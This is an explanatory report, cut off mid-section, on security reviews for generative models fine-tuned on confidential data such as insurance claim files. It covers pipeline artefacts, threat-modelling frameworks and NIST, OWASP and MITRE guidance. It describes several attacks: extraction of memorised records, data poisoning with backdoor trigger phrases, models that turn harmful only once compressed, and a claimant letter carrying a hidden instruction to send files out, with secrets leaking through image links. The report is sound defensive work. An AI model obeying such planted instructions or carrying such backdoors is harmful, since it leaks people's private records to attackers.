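# Security review of generative AI models trained on confidential data

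## How generative models are trained on confidential data and what a security review examines

A generative model is a program that produces text, code or images using patterns it learned from examples. Many organisations take a model that somebody else has trained, called the base model, and train it further on a smaller set of their own documents, which is called fine-tuning. These documents are often confidential, such as claim files, source code, contracts or patient records. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine what it does, and the weights can retain particular passages (memorisation) as well as general patterns. A security review identifies what needs protecting, who might attack it and how, which weaknesses matter, and what evidence would justify releasing the model.

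In June 2026, for example, the American insurer Travelers (2026) announced TravelersLLM, a language model that its engineers and data scientists had trained on company documents. Travelers says on its careers site that the model was trained on more than 3 million documents and makes the company's institutional knowledge available to all of its more than 30,000 employees. Its uses include underwriting, claims and service, according to the trade publication Carrier Management (2026). The announcement does not name a base model, but *The Market Is Finally Making Fine-Tuned Models Happen*, by the research firm Forrester, lists TravelersLLM among models that companies have built on open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

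The announcement reports no leak and does not say whether the documents include claim files. If an insurer did train a model on claim files, a clerk in motor claims might ask about back injuries and get a paragraph from a named person's medical report that the claims system would not have let the clerk open. A departing engineer might copy the weights and query the model at home, where nobody logs the queries. A repair shop that knows its invoices end up in the training data might word them to shift the model's estimate of a fair price. The base model might also have had hidden behaviour when the insurer downloaded it.

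### The pipeline and what it leaves behind

The training pipeline consists of the data stores, code, machines and accounts used to turn data into a deployed model. Every stage produces or uses files, called artefacts, and many of them remain after the project ends. The table roughly follows the order of Google's *Secure AI Development Primer*.

| Stage | Typical artefacts | Confidential content |
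|---|---|---|
| Collection | Raw extracts from business systems, records of sources and permissions | Full text |
| Cleaning | Cleaned dataset, labels, any table linking pseudonyms to names | Whatever the filters missed; the linking table undoes the masking |
| Storage | Working copies and backups near the training machines | Full text |
| Training | Code, configuration, run logs | File locations, sometimes passwords or sample records |
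| Checkpoints | Copies of the weights saved during training | No readable text, but questions may draw it out |
| Evaluation | Test questions, reference answers, model outputs, scores | Full text where the tests come from real files |
| Model registry | Packaged weights, version history | As for checkpoints |
| Deployment | Running copy, standing instructions, access settings | As for checkpoints, plus anything secret in the instructions |
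| Logs | Users' questions and the model's answers | New secrets that users typed, and old ones that the model repeated |

Datasets, test sets and logs contain the confidential text in readable form. Checkpoints and packaged models contain only numbers, far too many to inspect by hand, so a reviewer who searches the company's storage for customer names will find the datasets but miss the checkpoints. But the models can still reveal the text. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, warns customers in *Encryption of custom models* that fine-tuned models can replay some of their training data. Extraction means deliberately getting a model to do this, while membership inference means working out only whether a given record was in the training data.

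Engineers usually collect training data by copying it into storage close to the training machines, because training reads the data repeatedly and distance slows this down. The copy tends to lose the source system's file-by-file permissions. Engineers then clean the data by removing duplicates, broken records and wrong labels, and this is also the stage at which to remove sensitive details. Which details to remove depends on the model's purpose. Google suggests filtering anything that looks like a credit card number from any source, while a model trained on public data may need to keep the names of public figures. Google also advises recording each transformation, so that people can trace which models used a dataset if it later turns out to be tainted or unlawful.

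A project at the company T-Tech shows how quickly the artefacts multiply. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (Tsymboi, Stoianov and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team adapted an open-weight model, Qwen3-32B, to serve more than 200 internal applications. About a fifth of the data for the model's general abilities came from logs of the company's own AI platform. A larger model rewrote the answers in that data, so it processed the logged prompts too. The team drew its test set from the same traffic, and human annotators checked the reference answers, so people also read some of the data. After one shared round of fine-tuning, the team trained three copies of the model for different skills and merged them in two steps. This produced six sets of weights: the shared checkpoint, three specialists, a half-merged model and the final one. All six derive from training on company logs,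 but only the final model had to go into service. A review should find out what happened to the other five, even though Google describes checkpoints as generally temporary.

### Kinds of training, and retrieval

"Fine-tuning" covers several procedures, and the reviewer needs to know which one the engineers used. In full fine-tuning every weight can change, and the result is a complete new model as large as the base model. (Google uses the word more narrowly, for training that freezes most of the weights and updates only the last few computations.)

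An adapter leaves the base model's weights fixed and adds a small set of extra ones. The usual method is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. For a table of weights *W* with *d* rows and *k* columns, training produces two tables, *B* with *d* rows and *r* columns and *A* with *r* rows and *k* columns, where *r* is small. The adapted model then uses *W* + *BA*, with *BA* multiplied by a scaling constant. If *d* and *k* are both 4,096 and *r* is 16, the adapter has about 131,000 weights, or 0.8% of the 16.8 million in *W*. Engineers can keep several adapters and load them onto one shared base model when needed, as Dellis describes in a conference poster on a platform for building adapters.

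Even a small adapter file may reveal a lot about its training data, as figures from the online community IrregularChat suggest. The community trained its own adapter, which has 267 million weights (0.85% of the total), on 4,178 examples that take up 10 megabytes. At two bytes a weight, the adapter occupies some 530 megabytes, about fifty times the size of the text. This does not prove that the adapter memorised anything, but it does mean that an adapter deserves the same protection as a full model until somebody has tested it.

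Some organisations go further than light fine-tuning. Thomson Reuters, in its *Thomson Technical Report*, argues for heavier continued training of open-weight models, which it contrasts with small-scale fine-tuning. A company can also train a model from scratch, starting with random weights instead of a base model. *Software Engineering LLMs* (2026) describes a company that trained its own coding model this way, with 92 billion weights, which now serves more than 100,000 internal developers. Such a company doesn't have to worry about a base model's publisher, but it must vouch for all the training data, which is far larger than any fine-tuning set.

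Retrieval is the alternative to training on the documents. The system keeps them in a searchable index, looks up relevant passages when a user asks a question, and gives the model those passages with the question. Retrieval doesn't change the model's weights, so deleting a document does not require retraining. The confidential data is in the index, however, which has its own weaknesses. Many products use both methods, and the review must cover both.

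### Who runs the model

Responsibility for security depends on who trains and operates the model. The *AI Security Overview* from the OWASP AI Exchange, an open guide with more than 170 contributors, distinguishes three arrangements. When a supplier hosts the model, the customer is still responsible for its own application, prompts, retrieved data and user accounts. An organisation that runs somebody else's model on its own machines also has to choose the model, check that the file is genuine, isolate the model and keep its software up to date. An organisation that trains or adapts a model is also responsible for the training data, the pipeline, the tests and the decision to release. A single product can combine all three arrangements, so the OWASP AI Exchange recommends recording responsibilities for each component.

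Fine-tuning a model at a provider falls between using a hosted model and training one in-house. AWS explains in *Providing secure access, usage, and implementation for generative AI model customization* that, on its Bedrock service, the training files sit in the customer's storage and the finished model goes into storage that AWS controls. According to AWS, Bedrock keeps none of the training data once the job ends, and a customer who encrypts the model with its own key can later withdraw the key to end Bedrock's access. The customer's reviewers can examine the data, the permissions and the key. Because they do not have the weights, they must test the model through the provider's interface and rely on the provider's assurances for the rest.

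The provider also decides how long the arrangement lasts. OpenAI is ending self-service fine-tuning, according to its *Deprecations* page. Organisations that had never used it lost access in May 2026, and existing customers cannot start new jobs from 6 January 2027. Models they have already tuned will run until OpenAI retires the base model. Other providers still offer fine-tuning; Microsoft's *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) promoted the same kind of service in February. A company that loses its provider will probably have to send its confidential data through a second pipeline, which the first review did not cover.

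Control over data is one reason to avoid providers altogether. Tsymboi and colleagues say that rules on where data may reside force enterprises to run models themselves, and *SR-Fraud* (2026), a study of payment-fraud detection, lists tighter data control as a benefit of doing so. But a hosted model must process its input in clear text wherever it runs, and as the OWASP AI Exchange notes, the vendor may protect that environment better than the customer can protect its own. An enterprise that runs the model in-house no longer has to trust the vendor, but its security depends more on the competence of the remaining parties.

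### Four questions and a diagram

A threat model is a structured account of what needs protection, from whom, by what routes an attack could come, and what the organisation will do about it. Most practitioners build one by asking four questions, which the security consultant Shostack (2024), in *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*, words as follows:

1. What are we working on?
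2. What can go wrong?
3. What are we going to do about it?
4. Did we do a good job?

People often change the first question to "What are we building?" Shostack objects that this makes the team analyse the whole system every time, including parts that nobody is about to change. His version suits model projects fairly well, because they move in small steps. At the company in *Software Engineering LLMs*, for example, research teams test new datasets between the big scheduled runs by further training an existing checkpoint. But the new model inherits whatever the old checkpoint memorised, so a team that reviews only the new dataset can still release confidential data from earlier training.

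The usual answer to the first question is a data-flow diagram, which shows where data comes from, what handles it and where it goes. Suppose an insurer fine-tunes an open-weight model on its own machines. In its diagram, arrows run from the claims system and the document archive into a training store. These arrows cross a trust boundary, a point where data or control passes between parties or components that the company trusts to different degrees. The claims system checks who may open each file, but every data engineer can read all the files in the training store. Another arrow brings the base model from outside the company into the training job, which trains it on the stored data. The job's checkpoints go to evaluation, and the chosen one goes to the registry and then to the machine that answers questions. Here another trust boundary separates the engineers' systems from the employees who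 use the model. Questions and answers both go into a log. If the insurer trains its next version on that log, as T-Tech did, an arrow also runs from the log to the training store, and anyone who can type a question can add text to the training data.

If a provider trains the model, the diagram needs another boundary around the training job, the registry and the serving machine. The OWASP AI Exchange recommends listing the artefacts at each step in the diagram and naming an owner or supplier for each artefact.

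To answer the second question, the team follows the arrows and asks what an attacker could read or alter at each one. This soon produces a long list, which the team shortens through vulnerability scoping, deciding which weaknesses apply to this system and matter enough to test or fix. Membership inference, for instance, matters only where a record's presence in the training data is itself sensitive, so the team doesn't need to test for it in a model trained on product manuals. The OWASP AI Exchange gives the example of a model trained on criminal histories, where everyone in the data is a convicted or alleged criminal.

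A team can answer the third question in the usual ways of risk management, by reducing the risk, removing it, accepting it or passing it to someone else. Shostack adds that a team may decide not to collect something because protecting it would cost more than it is worth. The same reasoning applies to a column in a training set. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025), writing with American, British and New Zealand agencies, advises classifying an AI system's output at the same level as its input data. If training data counts as input, a model open to 30,000 employees should learn only from data that all 30,000 may read, and few projects that aim to spread institutional knowledge would meet that standard without changes.

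The Threat Modeling Manifesto, in *What is threat modeling?*, softens the fourth question to "Did we do a good enough job?" For conventional software, the team can check that it drew the diagram, found threats and fixed them. The question is harder to answer for a trained model, because tests show how it behaved on the inputs tried but do not prove how it will behave on others. The OWASP AI Exchange therefore recommends that testers record the model version, configuration and data with every result, and retest after a change.

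### The attackers

| Attacker | Can see | Can change |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user | The model's answers, and any documents that retrieval adds | Their own questions; training data too, if logs feed it |
| Insider, such as a data engineer, annotator or administrator | Datasets, checkpoints or logs, according to their role | Labels, code, configuration, sometimes the deployed weights |
| Outside intruder | Nothing at first; then whatever a stolen account or flawed program opens | The same, within that account's permissions |
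| Data contributor, such as a claimant, a supplier or a seller of datasets | Their own submissions | Text that later enters the training data |
| Base-model publisher | Normally none of the confidential data | The base model's weights and accompanying code, before download |
| Provider | Prompts and training data in readable form while its machines process them | The model, its software, the logging rules and the retirement date |

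Attackers may start in one of these positions and move to another. An intruder who copies the weights can query the model without limit, and the model's owner can neither log the queries nor cut off access. The publisher's row includes the word "normally" because some model files carry code, and Google warns that malicious code in a model could read files on the training machine and send them out over the network. An insider may do harm unintentionally, by mislabelling examples or leaving a storage folder open. Data contributors are the easiest to overlook. An insurer's claimants, for example, have no account on any of its systems but write much of what its model would learn from.

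### Where reviewers disagree

There are three views on what the review should be based on. The first is that existing security practice, including access controls, encryption and supplier checks, can be extended to cover the model as one more valuable asset. The second is that a trained model can fail in ways those controls do not address, so it needs its own threat model and tests. The third is that no test gives enough assurance, so confidential data should be kept out of the weights.

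Many organisations hold a mix of views. The OWASP AI Exchange presents its guidance as an extension of an organisation's existing security programme, but much of it covers threats and tests specific to AI. AWS sells fine-tuning, but tells customers to filter out confidential data before fine-tuning if their applications must not expose it in any form.

The views differ on questions of fact: how much of its training data a fine-tuned model reproduces, which defences prevent this and with what drawbacks, whether an organisation can trust the data and base models it takes from others, and how attackers get into pipelines. If most attacks come through stolen passwords and open storage, the first view is the better guide to spending a limited budget. If models readily reproduce their training data for anyone who asks, securing the storage will not help much, and the choice is between the second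 view and the third.

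## The view that existing security practice can be extended to cover the model

In *Software Must Be Secure by Design, and Artificial Intelligence Is No Exception* (2023), Lai and Spring, two officials at the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), argued that AI is "a type of software system" and that its makers should start with the security practices the software industry already expects. "Secure by design" means treating customers' security as a core requirement from a product's first plans until its retirement. Lai and Spring complain that AI engineers have skipped much of this work. For instance, programs that open model files should guard against hidden code, and a product's list of components should include its models and their data. Later that year, CISA (2023) and its partner agencies extended their general secure-by-design guidance to companies that make AI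 systems and models.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes security standards for US federal agencies, takes a similar view. According to its *COSAiS Use Cases*, NIST's existing controls can manage the risks of AI systems by "methods similar to those required for any type of software". On this view, a team reviewing a fine-tuning project should add the datasets, checkpoints, adapters and logs to its inventory of assets. It should then protect them as it does other assets, by limiting who can read them, checking suppliers, writing code carefully, keeping logs and installing patches.

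### The case for starting with ordinary controls

An attacker who wants an insurer's claim files can get them more easily from the training store than from the model. One stolen account with read access to the store yields every file, complete and with names attached. Querying the model yields fragments at best, and the attacker has to work out which are real.

Lai and Spring reason in the same way about attacks on a model's answers. An attacker can change the answers by crafting misleading inputs or by breaking into the machine that runs the model, and attackers already have well-practised ways of breaking in. Lai and Spring conclude that problems specific to AI matter mainly when the rest of the system is secure. Their argument is about what to fix first and does not show that attacks through the model are rare. Its strength depends on how breaches and pipeline flaws occur in practice.

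Ordinary controls are also easier to verify. A reviewer can look up who has permission to read a storage folder and get a complete answer, which no test of a model can give. NIST points out that many organisations already have people and procedures for checking such controls.

Some of the disagreement is about whether AI changes threat modelling at all. Microsoft's *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies* tells teams to change the way they view trust boundaries, and to assume that an attacker has compromised both the training data and its provider. This puzzled Shostack, who wrote on the Shostack + Friends Blog that training data crosses explicit trust boundaries, all of which a team should be tracking anyway. Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* supports him, warning that data crossing a trust boundary may need validation in any system. But Microsoft singles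 out training data because no standard methods exist for detecting poisoned examples, which are inserted or altered to change the model's behaviour. A team that treats this boundary like any other may therefore still have no reliable way to check the data crossing it.

### STRIDE applied to a fine-tuning pipeline

STRIDE is a list of six kinds of threat that helps a team work out what can go wrong at each point in a data-flow diagram. It came from Microsoft's work on conventional software, while the OWASP AI Exchange has its own selection questions for AI systems. The table applies STRIDE to an insurer that fine-tunes an open-weight model on its own machines.

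| Threat | Example in the pipeline | Ordinary control |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing: posing as another person or program | An intruder steals the training job's password and requests claim files in its name | A separate identity for each job, with passwords that expire quickly |
| Tampering: altering data or code | An administrator swaps the approved adapter for another after evaluation | A digital signature on the approved file, which the serving machine checks |
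| Repudiation: denying an action when no record proves it | Three engineers share an account, and one of them relabels 2,000 claims | Personal accounts and a log that nobody can edit |
| Information disclosure: revealing data to the wrong people | A backup of the training store is open to all staff | Encryption, and the same permissions as the original |
| Denial of service: making a system unavailable | A faulty script keeps restarting training and takes the processors that answer questions | Limits on computing time, with alerts |
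| Elevation of privilege: gaining powers that nobody granted | Code hidden in the downloaded base model runs with the training job's permissions | Scanning the file and opening it on an isolated machine |

A security team could start work on all six of these examples this week without much knowledge of machine learning. *LLM in the Middle* (2025), a systematic review of threats to products built on language models, includes several similar examples, such as stolen keys and insiders who change configuration files or the model itself.

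The same review also lists a threat missing from the table, which is that a model may reveal sensitive information it memorised in training. This is also information disclosure. *STRIDE-AI* (2026), which adapts all six categories to generative AI, classifies memorised training data the same way, and it treats persuading a model to break its safety rules as elevation of privilege. STRIDE can therefore describe threats that arise inside the model. The controls in the right-hand column are harder to extend, because no file permission governs what a model has memorised. *STRIDE-AI* tested its framework on a retrieval chatbot, using 50 hostile prompts run three times each, so it offers no direct evidence about fine-tuning.

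### What NIST asks of model developers

Booth, Souppaya and colleagues (2024), in *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models*, set out what NIST recommends to organisations that train or fine-tune models. The document, numbered SP 800-218A, supplements NIST's framework for secure software development in general. Of its 48 tasks, 42 come from that framework, a few of them reworded. The six new ones ask developers to:

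- protect training and fine-tuning data from unauthorised access and changes
- protect the weights in the same way
- watch the development environment for suspicious activity
- examine data for signs of poisoning or tampering before using it
- record where the data came from, and note where nobody knows
- include adversarial samples, meaning inputs designed to cause errors, in training and testing.

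The proportions of tasks support the view that a model project is mostly a software project, but counting tasks is a poor way to judge how much risk each one covers.

A fine-tuning team should give each pipeline only the access it needs and keep sensitive data in approved environments. It should store weights separately from training data and let people reach the weights only indirectly, for example through a service that answers questions. NIST suggests considering a ban on all human access to the weights, which would stop a departing engineer from taking a copy. The team should verify and scan any outside base model, adapter or dataset before using it. Someone who did not design the system should review the design, and the team should test the model again after retraining it or adding a data source.

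Patching is harder to extend to models. A team can update a faulty software library without touching the model, but removing a record that should not be in the weights may require retraining from an earlier checkpoint. Booth and colleagues therefore advise developers to allow for the time and expense of rebuilding a model. They also recommend deciding in advance when to withdraw a model or return to a previous version, and preparing to continue the work without it. Without that preparation, an insurer that relies on its model to process claims will find it hard to switch the model off.

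SP 800-218A covers only cybersecurity. It leaves out most data privacy questions and the deployment and operation of finished systems, so a team needs other guidance for when employees start asking the model questions.

### How a control overlay adapts the catalogue

That guidance may eventually come from NIST's control overlays. *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (NIST, 2020), better known as SP 800-53, catalogues controls for all kinds of systems. NIST also publishes baselines, ready-made selections from the catalogue for systems where a breach would do low, moderate or high damage. An overlay customises a selection for one type of system. Its writers choose controls, change their wording where necessary, fill in values such as how often to scan, and add advice on applying the controls.

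In January, NIST (2026) demonstrated the method in an annotated outline for predictive AI (models that forecast or classify, such as one that predicts when a machine will break down). The outline assumes that the organisation already has the moderate baseline in place. It matches the attacks in NIST's taxonomy of adversarial machine learning to controls in the catalogue, then tailors each control to the system. The "least privilege" control, for example, normally limits people and programs to the access they need. The outline suggests giving each training pipeline a unique identity and restricting it to particular datasets, model files and computing resources.

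The outline discusses eleven controls without rewriting the requirement of any. For vulnerability scanning it proposes when to scan, including after significant changes to the model or pipeline; for the other ten it adds only explanation. This is good evidence that the catalogue is broad enough. The outline's list of further candidates includes differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one record can affect the result of training. But six of the eleven controls are outside the moderate baseline, so an organisation that only meets its usual standard would lack them. Existing controls can also require new work. Under "prevent exfiltration", a control against data leaving the system, the outline suggests testing whether an attacker can feed in information that helps extract more of the training data, which a firewall engineer wouldn't know how to do.

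The outline is incomplete, and NIST has invited proposals for controls that the catalogue lacks. In October 2026 NIST renamed the project from COSAiS to COSIS, short for Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems, because an executive order requires federal agencies to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (2026), still has only the January outline for predictive AI and lists the overlay for adapting and using generative AI as a proposed use case. NIST had planned to issue the first full drafts by the end of June 2026 and to complete the series in 2027.

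The taxonomy behind the overlays is changing too. On 9 November NIST (2026) released a draft of a new edition, focused on attacks on AI agents, which is open for comment until 18 December. The January outline refers to attacks by their numbers in the 2025 edition, so NIST may have to revise some of the matching. A team fine-tuning a language model today can follow the method, but it must choose and tailor the controls itself.

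### The international guidelines of 2023 and 2025

In 2023 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), CISA and 21 other agencies also published joint advice that applies to generative models, *Guidelines for secure AI system development*. At the design stage, they advise an organisation to confirm that AI suits the task and to model the threats, bearing in mind that sensitive data makes a system more attractive to attackers. The organisation should compare the security of training a new model, adapting an existing one and using one through a provider. If it chooses a provider, it should examine that provider's security. It should treat imported weights as untrusted code, scanning them and opening them in isolation.

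During development, the organisation should hold AI suppliers to the same standards as its other software suppliers. It should know where its models, data, prompts and logs are, and be able to restore a version it trusts. It should also document the sources of fine-tuning data and how long it will keep each dataset and model. As soon as training ends, the team should compute a cryptographic hash (a short code that changes if anyone alters the file) of the datasets, weights and checkpoints.

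The May 2025 guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners covers data handling in more detail. It recommends collecting no more than the project needs, masking personal details where possible and encrypting what remains. A signed, append-only ledger should record where data came from and what happened to it. Anyone who revises a dataset, including one for fine-tuning, should sign the revision. The team should check the database's certificate before each training run and, if the check fails, abandon the run and audit the whole database. Developers of base models should certify that their training data contained nothing they knew to be compromised.

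These measures would expose the engineer who secretly relabelled 2,000 claims, but they would do little about a repair shop that words its invoices to shift the model's estimates. A signature shows who approved a record and that nobody has altered it since, but the record may have been misleading when it arrived.

The 2023 guidelines treat AI as different from ordinary software in some ways. They state that organisations should consider vulnerabilities new to AI alongside the standard threats, and that some applications involving very sensitive data may need theoretical guarantees that are difficult or expensive to apply.

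### When the person asking has permission

The main objection to relying on existing practice is that authorised users could obtain confidential data they aren't permitted to see. Access control normally works file by file, but after an insurer trains a model on 50,000 claim files, permission to use the model extends to whatever it memorised from any of them. A motor-claims clerk could receive a paragraph from somebody's medical report while using a genuine account, asking a permitted question and opening no forbidden file. Encryption doesn't prevent this, because the system has to decrypt the weights to answer. The 2023 guidelines accept that attackers may be able to reconstruct training data by querying a model.

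Defenders of the view reply that the organisation can restrict and monitor such users. Lai and Spring concede that, because of extraction attacks, a risk-neutral policy would restrict a model as tightly as its training data. Booth and colleagues recommend tracking models trained on sensitive data and deciding whether to limit each one to people who already have access to that data.

Restricting access works, but it can defeat the purpose of the project. Suppose that 400 of the insurer's employees may read motor claims, 150 may read injury claims and 60 may read fraud investigations, but only 12 may read all three. Only those 12 could use a model trained on all three. The insurer could instead train a separate adapter for each department and keep its existing permissions, but it would lose whatever the model might have learned from the combined data.

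Booth and colleagues recommend logging and analysing all of a model's inputs and outputs, and the 2023 guidelines call for controls that detect and block attempts to extract confidential information through queries. This should work against someone who has to send thousands of strange prompts, because the pattern stands out and the organisation can close the account. It works much less well if a single ordinary question about back injuries brings up the medical report. A person reading the log would see a plausible answer, with no sign that it came from a real file, and the clerk would already have read it. The log would also contain another copy of the report, which is one reason the 2023 guidelines advise organisations to treat logs as sensitive data.

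The reply is therefore convincing for a model with few users, all of whom are allowed to read all its training data. If the whole company can use the model, whether the reply is convincing depends on how many questions it takes to extract a secret and how unusual those questions have to be.

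## The view that a trained model needs its own threat model and tests

If a fine-tuned model gives a clerk a paragraph from somebody's medical report, engineers cannot find and correct a faulty line of code, as they usually can when an ordinary program shows the wrong file. The model's answer depends on a very large number of weights, which training adjusted slightly many times, and the engineers cannot say which of them are responsible. Supporters of the second view conclude that a model needs its own threat model and tests, in addition to the controls on the storage, accounts and software around it.

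Few of them want to replace those controls. The NCSC's *Machine learning principles*, written for people who build or run such systems, are meant to accompany established security practice. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), NIST's taxonomy of attacks on AI, covers attacks that exploit how a model learns from data and leaves break-ins on the surrounding platform to the usual security references. Both agencies also wrote much of the guidance behind the first view.

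### What training adds to the problem

The NCSC tells developers that their data and its labels "determine the logic of your model". A company normally lets only a few programmers change the code that runs its business, and has a colleague check each change. But if an insurer trains a model on claim files, claimants, doctors and repair shops write much of what determines the model's behaviour, and nobody reviews a repair invoice the way they would review code. The insurer can't stop them writing, because it needs their invoices and reports. It could screen the text for poisoned examples, but the NCSC regards the available methods as a last resort because they have been tested mostly in academic settings.

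A trained model is also harder to repair than ordinary software. Vassilev and colleagues warn that organisations may be unable to audit a model's weights in the way they can often audit open-source code. The insurer can retrain without the offending medical report, but the NCSC advises treating a retrained model as a new one, because it may have lost correct behaviour and may answer quite differently in cases the old model could barely handle. A patch can also break ordinary software, but a programmer can see which lines changed, whereas full fine-tuning may change every weight.

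Even compressing a model can invalidate its tests. Engineers often use quantisation, which stores the weights at lower precision so that the model costs less to run. Vassilev and colleagues describe an attack in which the original model appears harmless but the compressed copy is harmful. Testing only the original would miss the harmful behaviour in the deployed copy.

A model can also pass a test and still leak confidential text. Suppose testers ask the insurer's model 1,000 questions, chosen at random from those employees actually ask, and see no confidential text. A model that leaked on 0.3% of such questions would still pass this test about one time in twenty, since 0.997^1000 is roughly 0.05. If employees asked 20,000 questions a day, that model would leak about 60 times a day. An attacker could make it leak more often by choosing questions likely to draw out confidential text.

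Vassilev and colleagues cite a theoretical result that if a model has any probability of behaving in an unwanted way, there are prompts that will trigger the behaviour. Training the insurer's model to refuse requests for medical details may therefore make leaks rarer without preventing them. The result does not show that such prompts are easy to find, and Vassilev and colleagues still see value in testing, which can make an attack take more effort than most attackers will spend. They suggest that organisations that rely on models in high-stakes settings may also need other safeguards.

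Testing has never proved ordinary software correct either, but programmers can also read the code, and in fields such as avionics and cryptography they sometimes verify it mathematically, at great expense. According to Vassilev and colleagues, nobody has yet scaled those methods up to the large models in use, and the common learning algorithms come with no proof of security. The owner of a model therefore has to rely more heavily on tests, although they cover a smaller share of what the model might do.

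### How NIST classifies attacks

NIST's taxonomy sorts attacks by the type of AI system, the stage at which the attack happens, and the attacker's goal, access and knowledge. For generative models, it lists four goals: obtaining restricted information, making the model give wrong answers that suit the attacker, stopping other people from using the model, and getting around the owner's limits on its use. The first goal, which NIST calls privacy compromise, matters most for a model trained on confidential data. It includes stealing the model as well as its training data.

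Access also comes in four kinds, and the insurer's case has an example of each:

- A clerk who can only ask questions has query access.
- A repair shop whose invoices go into training controls some of the training data.
- Someone whose letter the system retrieves and shows to the model controls a resource.
- An administrator who can alter the weights controls the model.

Some attacks need two kinds of access. To use a backdoor, for instance, the repair shop would have to get a trigger phrase into the training data and then include the phrase in later invoices.

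An attacker's knowledge ranges from white-box, where they know everything about the model, to black-box, where they know almost nothing and can only query it. A departing engineer who copies the weights and the dataset is close to the white-box end. A grey-box attacker is in between, and might know only which base model the insurer started from. This can help them because they can develop an attack on the public base model and then try it on the insurer's version. The NCSC therefore suggests reviewing even marketing material before publication for details that would help an attacker.

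Knowledge of the people in the training data can help an attacker as much as technical knowledge of models. Vassilev and colleagues report that extraction generally works better when the attacker's prompt is more specific and complete. A clerk who knows a claimant's name and accident date may therefore extract more than a stranger with a more sophisticated technique.

An instruction such as "test for leaks" is too vague to carry out until it specifies the attacker's goal, access and knowledge. The insurer might write: "An employee with query access, who knows a claimant's name and accident date but nothing about the weights, tries to obtain that person's diagnosis." The tester then knows which account to use, what facts to start from and what counts as success. A second test might give the attacker the weights, to show what could happen if they were stolen.

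### How MITRE ATLAS arranges techniques

NIST's categories cover what an attacker wants and can do. ATLAS, a public knowledge base run by the American non-profit MITRE, is closer to a record of how attacks proceed. It is modelled on ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on computer systems in general. Its tactics are the attacker's aims at successive stages, such as gathering information about the target or getting data out. Each tactic has a list of techniques for achieving that aim, with links to countermeasures and case studies. A team can use ATLAS to follow an attack through its stages and ask at which ones they would have noticed it.

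The NCSC explains that ATLAS draws on real incidents, demonstrations by security teams and academic research, so it includes techniques that criminals may not have used. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) introduced a label that distinguishes these cases. A technique is "feasible" if it has worked in research, "demonstrated" if it has worked in an exercise or demonstration on a realistic system, and "realized" if an attacker has used it in a real incident.

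The catalogue grew from 66 techniques and 33 case studies in September 2025 to 84 techniques and 42 case studies that November, according to Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained*. Cunningham and Dotter (2026) report in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* that the website can now filter techniques by maturity and that MITRE has moved to monthly releases. A major aim of the recent work was to cover AI agents, which can take actions as well as write text, so much of the new material will not apply to a model that only answers questions. A team should note which release it used, because a technique labelled "feasible" in one month may be relabelled "realized" by the next review.

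### Choosing threats with the OWASP decision tree

Neither catalogue shows a team which attacks matter for its own project, but the OWASP AI Exchange has a decision tree for this. The table lists the five questions that matter most to an organisation that fine-tunes models.

| Question | Answer | Threats to consider |
|---|---|---|
| Who trains or fine-tunes the model? | A supplier | A model that somebody poisoned before delivery |
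| | The organisation | Poisoned training data; direct tampering with the model during development |
| Who runs the model? | A supplier | Tampering with the running model, which the customer must trust the supplier to prevent |
| | The organisation | The same tampering, which its own staff must prevent |
| Is the training data sensitive? | Yes | Confidential text in answers; reconstruction of training data through repeated queries (model inversion); leaks from the engineers' systems |
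| | No | None of these |
| Is it sensitive that a record was in the data at all? | Yes | Membership inference |
| | No | None |
| Can the model trigger actions? | Yes | Greater harm from any manipulation, possibly including sending data out |
| | No | Manipulation mainly affects what people read |

An organisation that fine-tunes a model faces the risk of poisoning in both the base model and its own fine-tuning data, because the base model's publisher did most of the training and the organisation did the rest.

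Who does the security work depends mostly on who runs the model. If a supplier runs it, the review team checks contracts and evidence from the supplier instead of inspecting servers. The team must also find out what happens to the questions employees type into the model, which may be as confidential as the training data.

Answering the third question can save the most work. The OWASP AI Exchange notes that organisations don't need to protect against model inversion if their training data isn't sensitive, but that many do so anyway. These unneeded protections can waste money, and they may also make the model less accurate, because some of them alter the training data or the learning process. For example, a company that trains a model on manuals it already publishes on its website could get worse answers without protecting anything confidential.

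However, the answer must cover everything that goes into training. If the company later trains its manuals model on logs of customers' questions, the training data may become sensitive and the threats may apply again.

The insurer's team needs to decide separately for each dataset whether to test for membership inference, which is working out whether a person's record was in the training data. For most motor claims, this would reveal little more than that the person once had an accident, but for fraud investigations it would reveal that the insurer suspected them. Vassilev and colleagues give the similar example of a medical study of patients with a rare disease. If the insurer leaves the fraud files out of training, the team may be able to drop membership inference from the tests, so deciding what to test can also give the team a reason to change the design.

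The last question is about prompt injection, in which an attacker puts instructions into the text that a model reads. A claimant's letter might contain a hidden line telling the model to send other people's files to an outside address. According to the OWASP AI Exchange, such a theft is possible only if the attacker's text reaches the model, the model has access to sensitive data, and the system has a way to send the data out. If a company is worried only about leaks and its system has no way to send data out, the threat remains theoretical and needs no treatment.

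But a model may be able to leak a secret even if the team hasn't given it a way to send data. A manipulated model might write a link to a picture on the attacker's server, with the secret in the link's address. If the chat window loads pictures automatically, the employee's browser sends the secret to that server without anyone clicking. The reviewer therefore needs to check how the chat window displays answers as well as which actions the model is permitted to take.

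The tree can lead a team to overlook model theft in projects of this kind. It says to consider theft if the model is valuable intellectual property or if attackers could gain by fooling it with crafted inputs. An insurer might reasonably answer no to both and rule theft out. Yet the OWASP AI Exchange itself notes elsewhere that a thief with a copy of the model can attack it unnoticed. Model theft therefore belongs in scope whenever the training data is sensitive.

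### Two reviews of the same base model

Suppose the insurer and a machinery manufacturer each fine-tune the same open-weight model on their own computers. The insurer trains it on claim files, including fraud investigations, and the manufacturer trains it on its published manuals. Neither model can trigger actions, and neither chat window loads external images.

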